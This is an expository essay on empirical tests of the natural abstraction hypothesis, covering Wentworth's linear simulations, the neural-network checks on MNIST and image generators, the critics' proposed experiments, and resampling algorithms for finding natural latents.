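# Empirical tests of the natural abstraction hypothesis

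## What the hypothesis claims and what a test would have to measure

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that a fairly small set of high-level concepts can summarise the physical world, and that many different minds, human and artificial, will learn roughly the same set. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want), proposed it in essays on the forum LessWrong. He calls it an empirical claim, and he laid out a plan for checking it in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021).

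Here, an abstraction is a summary that discards most of a system's detail and keeps what is needed to predict other things. *Natural Abstractions* (Lang, Jenner and Chan, 2023), a long review and critique of Wentworth's work, gives the example of a computer. At the lowest level, more electrons move through its chips than anyone could track. An engineer can ignore nearly all of them and follow the voltages at various points, then ignore the exact voltages and treat the chip as a logical circuit. Each step discards an enormous amount of information but loses very little predictive power.

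The main reason to expect different minds to settle on the same summaries comes from physics. Most details of a system have no predictable effect on anything far away. Lang, Jenner and Chan give the example of a mouse fleeing a cat. The mouse needs to know the cat's position and direction, but not how each of its hairs moves, because those effects are lost in noise long before they reach the mouse. Many creatures with quite different goals would need the same two facts. A gas is an extreme case. Every collision between molecules multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their velocities, so after a short time only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume still help with prediction, as Wentworth explains in *The Plan* (2025). This would also be true for an alien or a superintelligence, since neither could know the starting state exactly.

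Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell also argue from language in *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024). A learner that had to work out which one-megabyte images contain a dog from labelled examples alone, with no prior narrowing of the options, would need about 2^8,000,000 examples, a number some 2.4 million digits long. People need about one to five, so they must have noticed dogs as a kind of thing before anyone supplied the word. Other people, who saw different dogs, must have noticed the same kind of thing. This is a good argument that humans share a short list of candidate concepts, but a much weaker one about minds in general, because human brains resemble each other in so many other ways.

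Wentworth's interest in the question comes from alignment. People care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly at all about the quantum states that make them up. If an AI system divided the world into quite different things, people would find it hard even to tell it what they want. If the hypothesis holds, the system will already have most of the relevant concepts.

### Three claims and the experiments Wentworth planned

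Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims and pairs each with an experiment, a scheme he repeated in his Project Update of September 2021.

1. Abstractability: for most physical systems, what matters far away fits in a summary much smaller than the system itself. The experiment is to simulate something realistic in low-level detail and see whether the information that one region carries about distant regions is low-dimensional, meaning that a few numbers can hold it.

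2. Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Here the experimenter runs the same sort of simulation and sees whether the summaries that come out are ones a person would recognise.

3. Convergence: many kinds of mind learn and use approximately the same summaries. The experimenter trains a predictor or an agent in a simulated world whose abstractions are already known, then looks for those abstractions inside the learner.

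Information at a distance is the information that the state of one part of a system provides about parts far away, where "far away" can mean distant in space, time or causal steps. The first two experiments depend on computing it, which is hard because the brute-force method has to average over every noisy variable in between. The third needs a way to check whether a network has learned a particular abstraction. Wentworth had neither tool in general form when he wrote the plan, and the first stage of the work was to build them.

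Wentworth treats abstractability and human-compatibility as plainly empirical, and convergence as more mathematical. Ideally, he wants theorems that state which learners pick up which abstractions in which environments, with experiments used to find out what the theorems should say. The eventual goal he imagines is an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that finds the abstractions in any environment and writes them in a standard format. Researchers would run it on the real world and check whether its output matched human concepts.

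Any one of the three claims can hold without the others. A simulation might yield a very small summary that no person has ever had a word for, and machines might agree closely with each other while disagreeing with people. The claims are also imprecise, because they put no numbers on "much smaller", "recognise" or "approximately the same". A reader who later reviewed *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* on LessWrong fairly complained that it did not explain what would count as success or failure. Lang, Jenner and Chan point out that some version of abstractability is uncontroversial, because engineers design circuits without tracking electrons. A test that the hypothesis could fail therefore has to specify in advance how small the summary must be and how much it may leave out.

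### Finer claims that a test can separate

Lang, Jenner and Chan divide the hypothesis differently, in a way that is more useful to an experimenter. They distinguish the claim that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions, which they call universality, from a claim about the right mathematics for describing those abstractions. Systems could converge for reasons the mathematics does not capture, so evidence for universality does not necessarily support the formal theory. They also divide universality into narrower claims.

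The hypothesis claims, in part, that most minds learn subsets of the same abstractions. For example, one mind may track a rotating gear's angle and speed, another its mass, and a third its temperature, but none of them tracks the thermal motion of one particular atom. Two learners can therefore keep different information without contradicting the hypothesis. It would count against the hypothesis if a population of learners all kept different information that didn't come from a small common pool. Nobody has settled exactly which minds the claim covers. Wentworth's working answer in 2023 was "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which seems meant to include both evolved brains and trained networks.

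A common pool is not enough to give crisp concepts. Suppose the gear has speed of rotation ω and temperature T. A mind could track ω, T, or both, or it could track only the mixture aω + bT, for some fixed numbers a and b. Varying a and b gives an endless family of mixtures, each keeping slightly different information about the gear. If real minds were scattered along that family, each would have a slightly different concept, and there would be no fact about which one was natural. The discreteness claim is that minds settle on speed and on temperature, with very little in between. Lang, Jenner and Chan allow for some variation, since slightly different abstractions may suit minds with different goals or surroundings. To test the claim, one would train many learners and see whether their concepts form tight clusters or spread across the range.

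Another part of the hypothesis is that general-purpose minds can learn all the natural abstractions. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but will learn it from very few examples on a first winter trip. So a missing concept counts against the hypothesis only if the mind still fails to learn it after encountering the thing, and experiments that compare learners have to rule out lack of exposure. Differences in size complicate these comparisons, because a much larger mind may track details that would not fit in a human head. Lang, Jenner and Chan state separately that humans and machine-learning models are both general-purpose minds in this sense, but they do not claim that humans already use every natural abstraction.

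The central mathematical claim is that natural abstractions are functions of redundant information, meaning information that can be recovered from many different places. A gear's rotation speed ω is redundant because one can estimate it from any small patch of metal, given the average velocity of the atoms there and the distance to the axle. A single atom's velocity is not redundant, since it can't be recovered from distant patches. The claim has content only because most information in the world is like the single atom's velocity. It does not imply that every function of redundant information is a natural abstraction. Any patch from which one can estimate both ω and the temperature T also gives an estimate of aω + bT, so such mixtures are as redundant as the quantities people have names for. An experiment could therefore confirm that a network's concepts are redundant throughout the data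 without showing whether natural abstractions form a discrete set.

### Mutual information, mediation and redundancy

Measuring any of this requires a few ideas from information theory. The *entropy* of a variable X is the uncertainty about it, in bits: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where the sum runs over the possible values of X. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy, and a flip of a two-headed coin has none. *Mutual information* is the amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. The readings of two thermometers in the same room have high mutual information, while two separate coin flips have none.

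Two variables are *conditionally independent* given a third if, once the third is known, neither gives any information about the other. For example, when a die may be loaded, a run of sixes makes another six more likely because it suggests a bias toward six. Someone who already knows the exact bias learns nothing about the next roll from the earlier ones.

The die's bias is a *latent*, a variable that nobody observes directly but that a model uses to explain or summarise the observed data. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* (2026), an introduction to Wentworth and Lorell's approach, points out that nearly all concepts are latents, even the concept of a ball in plain view. The eye receives a pattern of light, and the mind infers a ball from it.

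*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the current definitions. In them, X₁, …, Xₙ are the parts of the observations and Λ is the candidate latent.

- *Mediation* holds if the parts are independent of each other given Λ, so that P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ). Whatever the parts have in common goes through Λ.

- *Redundancy* holds if each part on its own determines Λ, so that for every i there is a function fᵢ with Λ = fᵢ(Xᵢ). Their illustration is a picture of a bicycle, whose colour one can tell from any little patch of the frame.

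A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions, exactly or approximately. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Let the parts be chunks of gas some distance apart, each with a huge number of molecules. Redundancy holds because any one chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature. Mediation holds because chaos has scrambled everything else, so once one knows the temperature, the exact positions and velocities in one chunk give practically no information about those in another.

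Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. The complete molecular state of one chunk trivially mediates between that chunk and the rest, but it contains a lot of detail that can't be inferred from any other chunk. A single bit recording whether the gas is hotter than 50°C is redundant, but it mediates badly because two chunks above 50°C still share their exact temperature. Together, the two conditions pick out all of the shared information and nothing else.

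Whether a system has a natural latent depends on how it is divided into parts. Neighbouring chunks of gas push on each other in ways that temperature does not account for, so the chunks have to be far enough apart. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives the example of three flips of a coin of unknown bias. The bias mediates between the flips, but no single flip reveals it. Anything a single flip does reveal can hold at most one bit, so the only serious candidate would be the outcome of that flip, which the other two flips do not determine. If the coin is instead flipped 1,000 times, with the first 500 flips as one part and the last 500 as another, the bias is a good natural latent, because either half is enough to estimate it. An experimenter who finds no natural latent may therefore have chosen a bad division rather than found a counterexample. Defenders of the hypothesis could blame the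 division for a negative result, so in a convincing test the experimenter would choose the division before looking at the results.

Definitions have also changed. *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023) used a weaker condition corresponding to redundancy, which required only that the latent be recoverable when any one part is ignored. Over 1,000 separate rolls of a die, the die's bias meets this condition because 999 rolls are enough to recover it, but it fails the stricter version because it can't be recovered from a single roll.

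Natural latents are relevant to convergence because of a theorem about translation between minds. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and each explains the connection between the parts with a latent that satisfies mediation. Bob's latent must then capture everything X₁ and X₂ share. If Alice's latent is redundant, meaning that each part alone determines it, then it is part of what they share. Alice's latent is therefore a function of Bob's, regardless of the internal structure of Bob's model. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that this is guaranteed only if Alice's latent is redundant. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so each must be enough to determine Alice's. The conclusion still holds approximately when the conditions are met with small errors.

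The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already agree in their predictions and in how they divide the world. "A function of" means only that a translation exists, and finding that translation from the activations of a real network could still be very hard.

The two conditions, applied to a single gear, don't establish discreteness either. A natural latent is unique only up to relabelling. A mind that stores two different mixtures of speed and temperature has the same information as a mind that stores the two quantities separately, and both versions satisfy the conditions. *The Plan* concedes that the mathematics constrains which information a mind needs far more than how the mind should represent it. Looking at several systems at once partly solves this problem. When two pistons containing different gases press against each other, they share a pressure but may have different temperatures,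 so pressure alone, rather than any mixture of the two, is the natural latent between them. Similarly, a second, colder gear that meshes with the first would separate rotation from temperature.

### What each kind of evidence can reach

Wentworth divides research on natural abstraction into "territory-first" work, which studies physical systems to find which summaries suit them, and "mind-first" work, which looks inside trained networks for what they have in common. Most tests clearly belong to one approach or the other, and the two approaches can test different parts of the hypothesis.

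Computing abstractions from a simulation is a territory-first method. It can provide evidence about abstractability, and about human-compatibility if someone compares the output with human concepts, but not about convergence, because the experiment includes no learner. Measuring whether a candidate such as temperature satisfies mediation and redundancy tests the redundant-information claim for one system under one division into parts. If the candidate satisfies both conditions, any mind that fits the theorem's assumptions also has that concept available, but whether a given network fits those assumptions has to be checked separately.

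Training networks in simulated worlds is the most direct way to test convergence, because the designer knows the ground truth and therefore what the learner should have found. But these experiments can't test abstractability, because the designer built the compact structure into the world.

Comparisons between separately trained networks can use real data, and agreement between the networks supports convergence. How much it supports the rest of the hypothesis is disputed. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), a LessWrong essay, argues that learners may agree because they face similar pressures and similar data, much as sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies, and that such agreement does not show the abstraction to be a feature of the world. A commenter replied that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use little time and memory, are close to universal. On either view,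 agreement between two very different learners is stronger evidence than agreement between two near-copies.

Testing human-compatibility requires comparing a system's concepts with people's, and a match is hard to interpret when the system is a language model. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* stresses that a latent is always relative to an environment, and a language model's environment is mostly text that people wrote. The model could have learned human concepts from that text even if the physical world did not require them. Vision models provide somewhat better evidence, although people chose what to photograph. Artificial agents that invent their own signalling code start without any human words, so a match between their signals and human categories would be evidence for both convergence and human-compatibility, to the extent that the designer's choice of task did not build those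 categories in.

The choice of concept limits what each of these tests can show. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) observes that Wentworth and Lorell repeatedly use gases, dogs and biased coins as examples and very rarely discuss concepts like friendship or goodness. It proposes a wider set of cases, including balls, oranges, an enclosed gas, dogs in general, one particular dog, monogamy and consciousness. Human-compatibility is a claim about everyday thought and language, which contain many more concepts like monogamy than like temperature. Passing a test on temperature therefore provides very little evidence about concepts like monogamy.

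## Wentworth's own attempts, from linear simulations to image generators

### A simulated world of 50,000 variables

Wentworth had already run one experiment when he published his plan, and he described it in April 2021 in *Computing Natural Abstractions*. The experiment tests abstractability in a world simple enough for ordinary matrix operations to compute information at a distance.

The simulated world is a Bayes net, a graph whose nodes are random variables and whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others. Each variable is a weighted sum of the variables that point to it, plus independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. Wentworth suggests picturing a solid object in a heat bath, whose chunks push on each other elastically while thermal noise jostles them. The 50,000 nodes lie on a plane, and each connects only to its neighbours in a mesh of triangles, so most pairs of nodes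 are many steps apart, just as most pairs of places in physical space are far apart.

He picked two distant neighbourhoods, X with 109 nodes and Y with 129, and computed how many numbers it takes to summarise everything in X that bears on Y. In a Gaussian system the answer lies in the covariance matrix Σ, which records how each variable in X varies with each variable in Y. A standard operation, the singular value decomposition (SVD), rewrites any matrix as a sum of paired patterns:

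Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here each u is a pattern across X, each v is a pattern across Y, and the singular value s measures how strongly the two vary together. A pair with s = 0 contributes nothing, so the number of nonzero singular values is the size of the summary.

That number could have been as high as 109. Wentworth found at most 7, and probably 3. The three largest values were about 600,000, 120 and 0.19, and the rest were around a thousandth or less. When he compared X with another distant neighbourhood, he found at most 8, and again probably 3. The top two patterns in X that mattered to each distant neighbourhood were nearly identical, with correlations of about 0.996, so roughly the same summary of X worked for both. The hypothesis predicts this too, since a summary that was different for each distant neighbourhood would be no use as a shared concept.

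The figure of three is less certain than it looks, because it depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Wentworth trusts an SVD to about one part in 100 million of the largest singular value. In the comparison with the other neighbourhood, the largest value was 7.5 × 10¹¹, so he had to treat a value of about 2,200 as possible rounding error, even though he had earlier counted a value of 120 as real. The very steep drop in the singular values is good evidence for a small summary, but the experiment doesn't establish its exact size.

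Wentworth also tested whether the summary was small only because the neighbourhood had few nodes on its edge. Those nodes are automatically a complete summary of the neighbourhood (a Markov blanket), because it affects the rest of the network only through them. As he enlarged a neighbourhood step by step, the number of edge nodes grew but the summary stayed the same size, so the SVD was finding something much smaller than the edge. Other runs gave summaries of two to five numbers, and the method failed mainly when the two neighbourhoods happened to overlap or lie very close together.

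Wentworth set the strength of the connections at the boundary between two cases. If connections are weak, noise wipes out all information over a distance and there is nothing to summarise, whereas strong connections make the whole network move together, so one number describes it. He thought a compact summary would be hardest to get at the boundary, and argued that a system that abstracts well there should abstract well everywhere.

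He also tried random graphs in which any two nodes are equally likely to be connected. No two nodes in such a graph are more than a few steps apart, and he expected the method to do badly. The summaries grew to 10 or 12 numbers, and summaries for different vantage points matched only some of the time. This is the most informative part of the experiment, because it suggests that much of the compactness comes from the space-like layout. The result is relevant to the physical world, which has such a layout. But Wentworth chose the layout, the linear rules and the noise at every node himself, so he tested whether worlds of this kind abstract well, not whether the real one does.

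The result also doesn't test human-compatibility, because it gives the number of patterns but not what they mean. One commenter guessed that the main pattern would be something like the average over the neighbourhood, and the next one the difference between its top and bottom, which would at least be quantities a person could recognise. The same commenter noted that the network contains nothing like an organism or a thermostat, which adjusts many things at once to hold some quantity steady. Random weights will rarely produce such coordination, and many everyday concepts refer to things that have it.

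### Why the method stopped at linear systems

Wentworth hoped to move from linear systems to mildly chaotic ones, learn from the results, and work up from there. In his September 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he reported that this plan had run into "a brick wall".

Two of the obstacles concern computation. The first is that the integrals in the brute-force calculation of information at a distance are, in general, #P-complete, which puts them among the hardest problems of counting solutions. The typical case need not be as hard as the worst case, but any practical method has to use approximations from the start. The second obstacle is writing down the answer. In Wentworth's example of a chair, the answer would be the probability of every joint state of the patches of wood in one part, given the state of the patches in another. With 100 patches and ten possible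 states each, the table would have 10¹⁰⁰ entries. People can think about chairs, so a more compact format presumably exists, but Wentworth didn't know what it was.

Chaos was the deeper obstacle. Wentworth treats an abstraction as the information that chaos doesn't wipe out, so his method had to distinguish that information from the rest. He had planned to approximate a chaotic system by a linear one in each small region and measure how quickly nearby trajectories separate there. That doesn't work, because whether information survives depends on what the trajectories do after they leave the region.

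A rule that doubles a number at every step shows why. On an endless line, someone who knows the starting number to within one per cent still knows the result to within one per cent after thirty steps. If the numbers instead lie on a circle, so that anything past 1 wraps back to 0, thirty doublings magnify an error of one part in a billion until it covers the whole circle, and the same person knows nothing about the result. The two rules look identical within any small region, so a linear approximation captures the doubling in both cases but misses the wrapping, which destroys the information.

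A commenter on Wentworth's update thought he had given up too much. The commenter argued that many useful systems aren't chaotic, and that Wentworth could have used existing tools to test abstractability on systems between loop-free linear networks and full chaos, such as linear systems with feedback. Wentworth instead went back to theory and produced the telephone theorem, which appealed to him partly because it replaces the intractable integrals with equations to solve.

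By September 2021 Wentworth felt "very close" to a program that would take in a low-level simulation and output its natural abstractions. At the end of 2022 he wrote that he had hoped to have efficient algorithms for this by the middle of the year, but that it "basically didn't happen". He and Jeffery Andrade had both tried to compute the abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. The game would have been a good test of whether the computed abstractions match the ones people use, since people who watch it easily pick out recurring shapes, such as the "gliders" that move across the grid. Neither attempt worked. Wentworth did not write them up, so it is unclear whether the algorithms were at fault or the game lacks the kind of summary they were looking for.

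### Checks on handwritten digits

In the summer of 2022 Wentworth turned to small neural networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. He describes the thinking behind these checks in *The Pragmascope Idea*, which develops his earlier idea of an abstraction thermometer.

A thermometer is useful because a single number for each object is enough to predict which of two objects will warm up when they touch. Wentworth points out that heat might instead have always flowed from red objects to blue ones, from blue to green and from green to red, in which case no single number would have worked. A "pragmascope", his name for a device that detects the concepts in a trained network, would need a similar regularity to be useful, and convergence is the obvious candidate. If convergence holds, two networks in which the device finds the same concepts should predict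 the same things accurately on new data. A network should also do well on questions that involve the concepts the device finds in it, and badly on questions that involve other concepts. These predictions could fail, but testing them requires the device.

As a start, he proposed a way to compare everything two networks have learned without first dividing either into concepts. The networks differ in design but are trained on the same data until their loss, the measure of error that training minimises, is zero. They have more parameters than they need, so many parameter settings give zero loss. These settings form the floor of a valley. Moving along the floor leaves the loss unchanged, while moving up the walls quickly raises it. The steepest directions are the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss L with respect to the parameters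 θ.

The steep directions are, roughly, where the data pin the network down most firmly. For each one, the experimenter works out what small change in the training data, dx, would shift the trained parameters that way. The shift dθ that a given dx produces follows from

H dθ = −(∂²L/∂θ∂x) dx

The experimenter then applies the same dx to the other network and computes how its parameters would shift. Wentworth predicted that they would shift along one of that network's own steep directions, because the two networks would have learned the same things.

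Readers raised two good objections. The first was that if every image has a white background, two networks might use different arbitrary combinations of white pixels as a constant, so a dx that strongly affects one network would have no effect on the other. The second was that a success would prove little, because two networks with zero loss already behave almost identically on the training data, and that alone might make their valleys similar.

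The test settled neither point. When Wentworth tried it on a simple MNIST classifier, a handful of images that the network misclassified or barely got right dominated all the effects. This is expected because, with the usual loss for classifiers, an image counts in the Hessian roughly in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the network's confidence in its answer. An image at 50% confidence therefore counts about 250 times as much as one at 99.9%, so the method was measuring which digits were hard to read. One reader suggested reweighting the images to correct for this. Wentworth agreed that it might work, but he had spent little time on the problem before moving on.

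Wentworth then moved on to image generators, where he got his most encouraging result. A generator is a network that turns a short list of numbers, its latent vector z, into an image x.

1. Choose a latent vector and compute the Jacobian J, the table of derivatives ∂xᵢ/∂zⱼ. Each entry gives the change in pixel i for a tiny change in latent number j. A generator with 20 latent numbers and 784 pixels would have a table of 784 rows and 20 columns.

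2. Take the SVD of J. Each singular value now links a direction in latent space to the pattern of pixel changes that it causes. A large singular value marks a local degree of freedom, which is some way the image can easily vary, such as a slight slant of the whole digit. A value near zero marks a change that no small adjustment of the latent vector can produce.

3. Take another generator, trained separately, and search for a latent vector that makes it output approximately the same image. Repeat the SVD and compare the pixel patterns. The comparison has to use pixels, because the latent numbers of the two generators have no common meaning.

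4. Go back to one generator, keep only the rows of J that belong to one patch of the image, and take the SVD of those. This gives the latent directions that the patch is sensitive to. Do the same for a patch that does not touch it.

Roughly the same directions were degrees of freedom in both generators. Within a single generator, patches that did not touch depended strongly on the same few latent directions and had little else in common. The shared directions correspond loosely to redundancy in the later definitions, and the lack of other connections corresponds loosely to mediation.

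This test repeats the linear simulation with a trained network in place of the random one. If the latent numbers vary slightly and independently, the covariance between patches A and B is J_A J_Bᵀ, where J_A and J_B are the rows of the Jacobian for each patch. For distant patches, sharing only a few latent directions means that this matrix has only a few large singular values.

Wentworth called this "rough heuristic testing" because he had not carefully derived the predictions from the theory, and he reported no figures. The results are encouraging, but both have fairly ordinary explanations. Two generators that imitate the same digits well must be able to vary a given digit in much the same ways, so their agreement may only reflect that both fit the data. Distant patches were bound to share some latent directions, because a generator computes every part of the image from the same short vector.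 It is harder to explain why they share only a few. Wentworth and a commenter also agreed that the method reveals little about what happens inside a network. It examines only how outputs respond to small changes, and two networks can respond identically while working in completely different ways.

### The complaint that there were too few experiments

In March 2023, nearly two years after Wentworth announced his plan, Lang, Jenner and Chan published *Natural Abstractions*, in which they called it a "worrying sign" that no major empirical test had appeared. Testing was the original reason for developing the theory, and in April, September and December 2021 Wentworth had sounded optimistic about running experiments soon. They argued that researchers who study the insides of neural networks were already making progress, without this theory, on whether different networks learn the same things.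 They were also sceptical of leaving the testing to others, since their own review was the first full formalisation of theorems that Wentworth had published about a year and a half earlier.

They sketched an experiment in an appendix to show that something could be done immediately. It tries to compute the most economical latent of MNIST images directly, then checks whether it means anything to a person.

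The experimenter first trains a model p(X) that assigns a probability to any image X, and freezes it. Next comes a network Λ that maps each image to some summary Λ(X). At the start Λ simply copies the image. Training then pushes down the entropy H(Λ(X)), which forces the summary to discard information, while a penalty keeps

I(Xᵢ; X≠ᵢ | Λ(X)) ≈ 0 for every pixel i

where X≠ᵢ stands for all the pixels except i. The penalty is the mediation condition, with single pixels as the parts. A full copy of the image meets it trivially, and the aim is to find the smallest summary that still does.

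The optimistic prediction is that Λ(X) will contain the digit's identity and something about the handwriting. Someone who uncovers an image bit by bit can soon guess that it is a six, and the guess helps to predict the part that is still covered. If they already knew the digit and the style, seeing part of the image would help them much less in predicting the rest. As a control, Lang, Jenner and Chan suggest training on images of one digit only, to see whether the summary then keeps the style and drops the digit. They also propose checking the result against a separate calculation of redundant information, made by repeatedly resampling the pixels and looking at what survives. The theory implies that the two methods should find the same information.

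They acknowledged several problems. The penalty has 784 terms, one for each pixel, and may be impossible to optimise. The model p(X) will give high probability to some images that look nothing like digits, which could distort everything computed from it. The real cause of the image, a person who meant to write a six, is not one of the variables, so the experiment can't test information at a distance in its original form. Training may also fail to find the smallest possible summary. The worst problem is interpreting the result. Nothing forces Λ to store the digit in a readable form, so an unreadable result could mean that the summary contains no human concept or that it contains one in a form people can't read. An unreadable result would therefore be very weak evidence against the theory, although a readable one would support it.

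Using single pixels as the parts makes the problem worse. Neighbouring pixels along the edge of a stroke predict each other even when one knows the digit and the style, so a summary that made all 784 pixels independent would have to record a lot of fine detail. Larger patches with gaps between them, like those in Wentworth's generator check, would suit the theory better.

Wentworth replied that he loved the experimental ideas and that his own checks the previous summer had been similar. But he said he was trying to reach the right answers quickly rather than assemble a defensible proof, so he ran experiments only when they would help him choose between ideas. He felt he already had plenty of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, and that the details still open were "exactly the details where it's hard to tell whether we're measuring the right thing". A few months earlier, he had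 explained that he spent most of his time on theory because a round of it took far longer than a computational experiment, which took him a few days or at most a couple of weeks.

This reply has some merit, since the classifier test measured the wrong thing and a clear definition of a natural latent might have prevented that. But it is better as a defence of how Wentworth spent his time than as a reason for anyone else to believe the hypothesis. Others can't check evidence that persuades him privately, and his most favourable result was available only as a few paragraphs in a comment thread. If experiments take days, writing them up would also have taken little time. At the end of 2022 he had noted that theory was moving faster than he expected and practice more slowly. He said this pattern can be a warning that a theory is losing touch with reality, though he did not think the gap was large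 enough to worry about yet.

In a later retrospective, one of the three critics stood by the criticisms and regretted not stating the main disagreement more bluntly. That disagreement was that Wentworth's writing had been "wildly more optimistic" than the critic's own view.

### An image editor and a fluid simulator

Later in 2023, Wentworth and Lorell's work on natural latents gave them conditions that tolerate small errors, which the earlier mathematics had handled badly, and they decided it was time to build something. The 2024 update to *The Plan* describes the result.

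The planned product was an image editor. They took a standard image-generation network and tried to find natural latents among its internal variables, so that a user could change those and leave the rest alone. They hoped natural latents would match human concepts better than the variables used in earlier editors of this kind, so that an edit would feel like changing a thing in the picture rather than a lot of pixels. Had it worked, it would have been direct evidence for human-compatibility, and users would have continually supplied corrections to the theory.

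They tried to "speedrun" the project by taking the easiest and crudest option at every step. They thought this might work, and that if it didn't, they would at least learn from the failure. After three to four months it had not worked very well, and they had learned little. Both now regard the project as "a pretty major mistake".

The failure taught them little and is hard to count against the hypothesis, because the method took so many shortcuts. Any of them could have caused the failure, and nobody had specified beforehand what result would indicate a problem with the theory rather than the implementation.

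A reader asked how this fit with the 2022 generator check, which Wentworth had said worked "quite well". He answered that both attempts had succeeded to about the same degree, but his standard had risen. In 2022 he was content if the method could "move any stuff in any natural way at all", while for the editor he wanted operations like moving one person's head. This makes the earlier result look more modest, because a method can find directions in which an image varies smoothly without finding the objects in it, and human-compatibility is a claim about objects like heads.

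Wentworth and Lorell also spent several weeks of 2024 applying natural latents to fluid mechanics, without notable results so far. The problem is attractive because fluid simulations need summaries at several scales, and at present a person has to choose which quantities to track at each scale and write the code for every level. A program that found those quantities itself could, in the ideal case, make existing simulators obsolete. This would be a much better test than the image editor, because one can compare a simulator's predictions with a detailed calculation and measure how much computing time the summary saves, instead of judging whether an edit feels natural. It is also close to the experiment Wentworth originally planned for abstractability.

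Some readers wondered why Wentworth worked with images when most research on the insides of networks had moved to language models. He answered that he wants to learn about patterns in the physical world, and that pixels have a simpler relation to that world than words do. If a researcher finds that a language model links "human" and "dog" in some way, it is still hard to work out what this implies about actual humans and dogs. A link between the human-shaped and dog-shaped parts of generated photographs is fairly direct evidence of where dogs tend to be. His critics replied that a photograph is a messy projection of a scene from one angle in one light, whereas text is already expressed in the concepts people use. Text's reliance on human concepts is an advantage for most purposes but a serious drawback in a test of human-compatibility, so Wentworth's choice seems right.

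### The two approaches in 2025

By the end of 2025, Wentworth and Lorell had shifted their main effort from natural latents to looking for what they call the next foothold. The 2025 update to *The Plan*, which introduced the division into territory-first and mind-first work, also lists what each lacks.

On the territory-first side, the theory of natural latents can identify which quantities matter at a distance, but not how those quantities affect each other. For a gas, it might identify pressure, volume and temperature without giving the law that connects them. It also has no general method for sampling realistic low-level detail from a summary. Suppose you know the temperature of a gas and want to generate a plausible arrangement of the molecules in one small region. The molecules just outside affect those inside, so you must first generate a plausible boundary, and Wentworth and Lorell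 don't know how to do that either. Both gaps would matter to a fluid simulator, which has to predict how its summary quantities change and needs some way to recover detail when the summary isn't enough.

The mind-first side is less developed. The plan is to train networks of several designs on images or video of real physical systems and compare their internal representations. But a researcher who doesn't yet know what a natural abstraction looks like can't easily recognise one inside a network. Wentworth and Lorell would like to find general laws for how any pattern in the data changes a network during training. Researchers could then infer the patterns from those changes, including patterns nobody had thought to look for. Wentworth and Lorell describe this area as wide open and have only some candidate tools. One is singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that relates what a model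 learns to the shape of its loss landscape. A commenter objected that the theory in its basic form describes an ideal learner that considers every possible setting of the parameters, while real networks improve by small local steps and may never reach solutions the ideal learner would find.

Another commenter criticised the whole programme's approach, arguing that Wentworth and Lorell jump from a few examples to a general theory of abstraction, a habit Francis Bacon criticised in the followers of Aristotle. The commenter thought this led them to lump together different things, such as one particular tree and the general category of trees, and recommended studying individual words in great detail, then groups of similar words, and generalising slowly from there.

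## Algorithms for finding natural latents

In the gas and biased coin examples, a person proposes a likely latent, such as the temperature or the bias, and then checks whether it satisfies mediation and redundancy. An algorithm for finding natural latents would start without a proposed latent and take only the joint distribution P(X₁, …, Xₙ) of the observed variables as input. It would output a conditional distribution P(Λ | X₁, …, Xₙ), which gives the probability of each value of the latent for any observation. Wentworth and Lorell describe one such method in *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*.

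### Redrawing every variable at once

An earlier form of the method redraws one variable at a time. *What is it that makes the concept of “pencil” a good abstraction?*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, illustrates it with a collection of genomes. The method discards one genome and uses the others to draw a plausible replacement. If all the others begin with ATGAA, the replacement will too, and if a tenth of them have a certain mutation, the replacement will have it about 10% of the time. After many rounds, each replacing a randomly chosen genome, what the genomes had in common should remain, and the peculiarities of single genomes will be gone.

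The newer method needs only one round.

1. For each variable Xᵢ, work out its distribution given the actual values of all the others, P(Xᵢ | X≠ᵢ).

2. Draw a new value X′ᵢ from that distribution. Every draw uses the original values of the other variables, never the redrawn ones.

3. Treat the whole list of new values, X′ = (X′₁, …, X′ₙ), as the latent.

Suppose the variables are three batches of 500 rolls of the same loaded die. To redraw the first batch, one uses the other 1,000 rolls to work out which biases are plausible, picks one of those at random, and simulates 500 rolls with it. The other two batches are redrawn the same way, each with a newly picked bias. The 1,500 simulated rolls share nothing with the originals except nearly the same bias. In general, if a natural latent exists, each variable consists of that latent plus noise that the other variables carry almost no information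 about, so redrawing replaces the noise and keeps the latent.

X′ contains the natural latent but does not isolate it. In the die example, X′ is another 1,500 rolls, and someone who had never thought of bias would not see it in them. The method can therefore show that a natural latent exists without identifying it, which makes the method a poor test of human-compatibility.

In 2023 Wentworth and Lorell had only conjectured that X′ is an approximate natural latent whenever one exists. The later post proves this and bounds the error. An approximate latent has separate errors for mediation and redundancy, and reducing one may increase the other, so there is usually no single best latent. Wentworth and Lorell instead show that X′ is "competitively optimal", meaning that it is at most a bounded amount worse than any other latent. The mediation error of X′ is never larger than its redundancy error,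 so only redundancy needs checking. If another latent has small errors, the redundancy error of X′ is at most nine times one of them plus seven times the other. The proof needs at least three variables.

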